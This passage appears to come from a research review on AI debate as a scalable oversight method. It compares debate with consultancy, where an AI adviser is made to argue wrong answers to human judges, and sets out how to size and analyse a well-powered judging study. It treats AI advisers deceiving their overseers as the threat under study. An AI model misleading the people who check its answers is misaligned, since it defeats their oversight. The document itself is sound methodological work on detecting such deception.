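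Critics have suggested two ways around the problem. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, by Sudhir and colleagues, proposes one of them, which keeps the forced assignment but replaces judge accuracy with a measure of how much better honest speakers do than dishonest ones. The main result still holds on this measure. If we treat shares of sessions won as rough probabilities, debate scores about 2.0 and consultancy 0.9 to 1.0 in the 2024 study, and 0.85 and 0.29 in 2025. Consultancy scores higher only with the GPT-4 speakers of 2023 (1.7 against 1.3), which were poor at deceiving judges.

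Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed changing the baseline instead, by letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. An adviser who wants only to persuade would often choose the truth and lie mainly where the lie was more convincing, because honest advisers convinced judges more often than dishonest ones in all three studies in the table. No human-judge study described here has tried this, so nobody knows whether the share of honest advice would pass the thresholds above. Kenton and colleagues did let the speakers choose in experiments with model judges, and wrong answers still convinced the judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

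Michael and colleagues defend the forced version as a deliberate worst case of training on human approval. They warn that the deception it models may become more common and harder to detect as AI systems gain expertise. The even split also gives judges the same starting odds as in a debate.

This defence is sound on whether an opponent protects judges from a dishonest expert, and the evidence for that protection is strong. It does not justify treating the nine-point average as the improvement a developer would see. A developer whose system gave correct advice 95% of the time might lose accuracy by adding an opponent. But a developer who needs debate because nobody can check the answers cannot directly measure that 95%, and the remaining 5% could include the most harmful answers.

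Comparing debate with unaided judges avoids the argument about consultants, and judges did better with debate than unaided in studies from 2024, 2025 and 2026. But unaided judges are easy to beat. In the 2025 study, judges started at 61% in the consultancy sessions. By the same formula, a consultant who was right only 52% of the time would have left them at 61%, so almost any adviser who was right clearly more than half the time would have helped too.

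## Designing a debate study that can show a gain or rule one out

Most of the null results so far are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain, and the pooled gain over consultancy is a poor guide to how debate would do on a new task. A study planned for the purpose could determine whether debate gives a useful gain on one task. Suppose researchers have a new collection of two-choice questions about long documents and want to know whether static debate makes judges more accurate than consultancy does. As in the 2023 and 2024 studies, judges cannot see the documents and the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. On fairly cautious assumptions, the study would take about 3,100 judgments and 1,200 person-hours.

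### Piloting the baseline and the ceiling

The researchers first draw 100 questions at random, which they will not use again. Three people answer each question unaided, three after a consultancy, and three after reading the whole document. If the three groups are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, debate has about 20 points of headroom over consultancy.

With 300 judgments per group, the margin of error is about three points for the readers and five to six for consultancy. That is precise enough to distinguish a task with 20 points of headroom from one with five. The readers will make some mistakes, so their score is a slightly low estimate of the ceiling.

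Faulty questions can lower the ceiling much further than researchers expect. Elasky and Nakasako, who tested debate with language models as judges, found that 171 of the 1,140 tasks in a popular set of programming problems had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the set raised their judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points. They also noticed that debaters often exposed these faults when they disagreed, while consultants did not. It therefore makes sense to include a few dozen debates in the pilot too, and to check them for arguments about what the question means.

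### Choosing questions with headroom

If judges in the pilot had scored 88% in consultancy, the researchers would want harder questions. If they instead ran the main study and then dropped the questions that judges answered well, the results could show a gain even if debate had no effect.

Suppose every question is equally hard, and judges are right 75% of the time under both protocols. Five judges answer each of 200 questions in consultancy, and five others answer it in debate. By luck alone, all five consultancy judges will be right on about 24% of the questions. If the researchers drop those questions as too easy, consultancy accuracy on the remainder falls to 67%. Debate accuracy is still 75%, because the researchers did not use the debate answers to decide which questions to drop. Debate now seems to have an advantage of almost eight points, with a p-value of about 0.001, although it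 has no effect on accuracy.

Collecting new judgments on the selected questions removes this bias, because the luck doesn't repeat. But if the researchers chose the questions by their consultancy scores, the result can still mislead readers about the whole collection. Imagine that judges score 60% in consultancy and 80% in debate on half the questions, and the reverse on the other half. Debate has no advantage overall, but if the researchers keep only the questions that were hard in consultancy, debate will score 20 points higher on them, even with new judges.

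Researchers can avoid both problems by selecting questions with a measure that involves neither protocol. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used the scores of QuALITY's original readers. For a new collection, researchers could use the scores of unaided judges and of people who have the document. They would write down the selection rule, try it on a second pilot sample if the first left too little headroom, and then apply it to questions that no judge in the study has seen.

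Selecting questions still limits the conclusion to questions like those selected. If the rule keeps the hardest third of the questions and debate adds five points on those, the gain over the whole collection could be less than two points.

### One comparison and a margin

The researchers publish a dated plan that names one primary comparison, the accuracy of all judgments in debate minus that of all judgments in consultancy. They can test it at the 5% level without correction. Any other comparison, such as debate against unaided judges, goes into a secondary set with a Holm correction.

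Researchers also have to state the smallest gain that would matter. Five points is a reasonable choice because it would prevent one in five of the mistakes that judges make in consultancy and close a quarter of the headroom. The pooled gain is larger, at about nine points, so a study designed to detect a five-point gain would almost certainly detect an effect of the usual size.

The same five points can serve as the equivalence margin. An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss as large as the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. If the true gain is zero, the number of independent judgments per condition for 80% power is:

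n = 2.93² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The 2.93 replaces the 2.80 in the formula for detecting a gain, because both tests have to succeed. With p at 75%, n is about 1,290. Detecting a true five-point gain takes only about 1,090, so the equivalence test determines the study's size.

The standard error of the gain, adjusted for clustering, would be about 1.7 points. An observed gain above 3.3 points would then be significant, and one between −2.2 and 2.2 would pass the equivalence test. Only positive results between 2.2 and 3.3 points would do neither. In the 2026 comparison of debate with consultancy, the standard error was 7.6 points, so even an observed gain of zero would not have ruled out a true gain of 12 points.

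Researchers have to publish the margin before the results, or they could widen it until a null result counts as ruling out a gain. Narrowing the margin from five points to three would raise the number of judgments needed from 3,100 to about 8,600.

### Judges, questions and hours

The allowance for clustering depends on how the researchers distribute the judgments across judges and questions. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.15 for questions and 0.05 for judges, and half of each kind of variation is common to the two protocols. Every judge works under both protocols, and every question appears in both, with different judges. If each judge makes ten judgments per protocol and each question receives two, clustering by question does not change the variance, and clustering by judge raises it by 20%. The study then needs 1,550 judgments per condition. Each question can have one consultancy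 with an honest consultant and one with a dishonest consultant, so that the consultant is dishonest in exactly half of the consultancies.

The earlier studies used about 20 judges, which is too few under these assumptions. Differences in how much each judge gains from debate would keep the standard error above 2.1 points, however many decisions each judge made. Reaching the target of 1.7 points would take at least 33 judges, even with unlimited decisions from each.

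Published studies give a rough idea of how long judging takes. Khan and colleagues reported more than a thousand hours for about 4,300 judgments, which is around 14 minutes each, or less if those hours included training. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checking a language model's answers took about seven minutes per question in one experiment and were asked to do about 20 minutes of online research in another.

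The table compares three ways to reach the same precision, assuming each judgment takes 14 minutes. The last two columns add training time for each judge. Two hours would cover a short course, and the 48 practice questions in the 2024 study would take roughly 11 hours.

| Judgments per judge | Judgments per question and protocol | Judges | Questions | Total judgments | Hours with short training | Hours with long training |
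|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 155 | 775 | 3,100 | 1,030 | 2,430 |
| 20 | 5 | 184 | 368 | 3,680 | 1,230 | 2,880 |
| 60 | 5 | 83 | 497 | 4,970 | 1,330 | 2,070 |

If judges need little training, the cheapest design uses many judges and many questions. If they need long training, it is better to train fewer judges and have each make more decisions.

If reading a document and answering takes 25 minutes, the pilot adds about 200 hours, mostly for reading. That brings the first design to about 1,240 hours, or $43,000 at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. At seven minutes per judgment the total would be about 850 hours, and at 20 minutes about 1,600. These figures leave out writing and checking 775 questions. The 2024 project took a similar amount of judging time, spread over ten experiments, so a group with that budget could afford one comparison that gives a clear answer.

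### When the adviser is usually right

The consultant in this plan is wrong half the time. A developer's model may be right far more often, so judges who simply believe it would already score high. Recchia and colleagues tested two forms of help for judges in this position. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three-quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

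In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read an argument for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Both groups had started at about 55%. The planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments, but the simple interval for the four-point difference runs from about −2 to 10 points. The researchers had chosen the sample size to test whether people with the model would beat the model alone, not whether the arguments helped. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments did better than the others on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001).

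In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). The published standard deviations imply an interval of roughly −3 to 1 points for the list's effect, so this null result rules out a five-point gain, at least on these 48 questions.

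The experiment also shows why it helps to name a primary test. Recchia and colleagues had registered the comparison of accuracy as one of three primary tests, and none was significant. In a secondary model, people with the list improved slightly less than the others (p = 0.01), and in the first of two waves the list significantly lowered accuracy. Without that registration, the researchers could easily have presented the list as harmful.

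A participant who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have got 36 of the 48 questions right. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a gain of four questions, which would have meant correcting a third of the model's 12 mistakes without rejecting any of its right answers. Online research did not help people do that, and it made them more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Higher scores were possible, since two of the ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer scored 90% and 88%, above all 106 participants in the main experiment.

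Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which human judges using any such protocol had beaten a modern model that picks its own answer. Their own null results are only weak evidence against debate, because they tested only simple forms of help. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), notes that they did not try multi-turn debates.

In human studies from 2023 to 2025, an opponent helped judges when the consultant was dishonest and did some harm when the consultant was honest. These results suggest that if the adviser were right 75% of the time and judges stayed equally suspicious, a full debate might change their scores by between a loss of two points and a gain of four. The planned study would probably miss a gain that small. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, a judge who believed everything it said would already score 95%,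 so even a perfect protocol could add only five points.

Researchers could add more questions that the adviser gets wrong, but judges who noticed the extra mistakes would trust it less, and the study would no longer be about an adviser who is usually right. It would be safer to keep the natural mix of right and wrong advice and plan two tests. The first would check whether debate raises accuracy when the adviser is wrong, and the second whether any loss of accuracy is smaller than a stated margin when the adviser is right. If a quarter of the 3,100 judgments involve wrong advice, the first test could detect a gain of about 11 points, much less than the 20 to 33 points seen before. Because debate would have to pass both tests, neither needs a correction for multiple testing.

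### Whether model judges can supply the missing sample

Language models can judge debates at a tiny fraction of the cost of human judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. They found that debate beat consultancy and that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. They also tested consultants who argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. On reading tasks, judges were more accurate with these consultants than with debates. Debate did better only when the chosen answer was wrong, as it did with human judges.

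Even five million model calls leave a good deal of uncertainty when each task has 128 questions, because repeating a question does not make it any more representative of other questions.

Later results vary widely with the choice of models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debater and judge on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, comparing debate with a consultant who argued for its own answer. Three pairs gained 7 to 16 points from debate on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, and the other two gained nothing. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, mostly with smaller models, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better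 in one. When both debaters had written faulty programs, one judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after hearing two consultants.

People and models can also react differently to debates on the same claims. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges alongside their 507 human ones, with the same model writing the debates. People became more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.07), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Part of the contrast arises because the larger models already knew most of the answers. When the researchers instructed these models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%, the effect of debate ranged from a small loss to a gain of ten points. Some models responded much as people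 did, but the human data were needed to identify which ones.

This rules out simply replacing people with models, and high agreement between the two is not enough to justify it either. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if a proxy score agrees with the true one in 95% of cases, the average can still be off by five points in either direction. If two protocols were off by that much in opposite directions, the comparison could show a false gain of ten points. Arawjo likewise found that significance tests on raw model scores give too many false positives, even when researchers have confirmed that the model agrees well with people.

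Prediction-powered inference is a way to use the model's judgments without trusting them. Researchers have people judge some of the transcripts and a model judge all of them, then use the overlap to correct the model's average:

estimate = model accuracy on the extra transcripts + (human accuracy − model accuracy on the shared transcripts)

Suppose people judge 200 debates and get 168 right (84%). A model judges the same 200 and gets 162 right (81%), then judges 10,000 more and gets 80% right. The model scored three points lower than people on the shared debates, so the estimate of human accuracy is 80 + 3 = 83%.

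The correction removes the model's bias, but it improves precision only if the model's mistakes match people's closely enough. If exactly one of the model and the human judge was right in 40 of the 200 shared debates, the standard error of the estimate is 3.2 points. The human judgments alone have a standard error of 2.6, so adding the model's 10,000 extra judgments makes the estimate less precise. A refined version gives the model less weight when its mistakes match people's less closely. This lowers the standard error to 2.5, an improvement worth about 20 extra human judgments. If the model and the human judge had differed in only 14 debates, the refined version would have been worth about 260 extra human judgments.

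In general, the method can multiply the effective number of human judgments by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and model results. ρ is about 0.3 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the model judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By that rule, the model judge in the first case is too poor to use, because ρ² is about 0.1.

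Dorner and colleagues proved that if a model judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it cannot reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, whatever unbiased correction researchers apply. The proof covers any right-or-wrong score used as a substitute for true labels, so it extends to a model standing in for human judges. The limit then applies if the model's result matches the human judge's no more often than human judges are right. This is true in the first case, where the results match in 80% of debates and human judges are right in 84%, but not in the second, where the results match in 93%.

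Even two fairly accurate people often disagree, so the first case is probably closer to what researchers would find. A model judge could at most halve the planned study, to 1,550 human judgments. With a correlation of 0.3, the model judge would reduce the 3,100 judgments by about 300, or 70 hours of judging.
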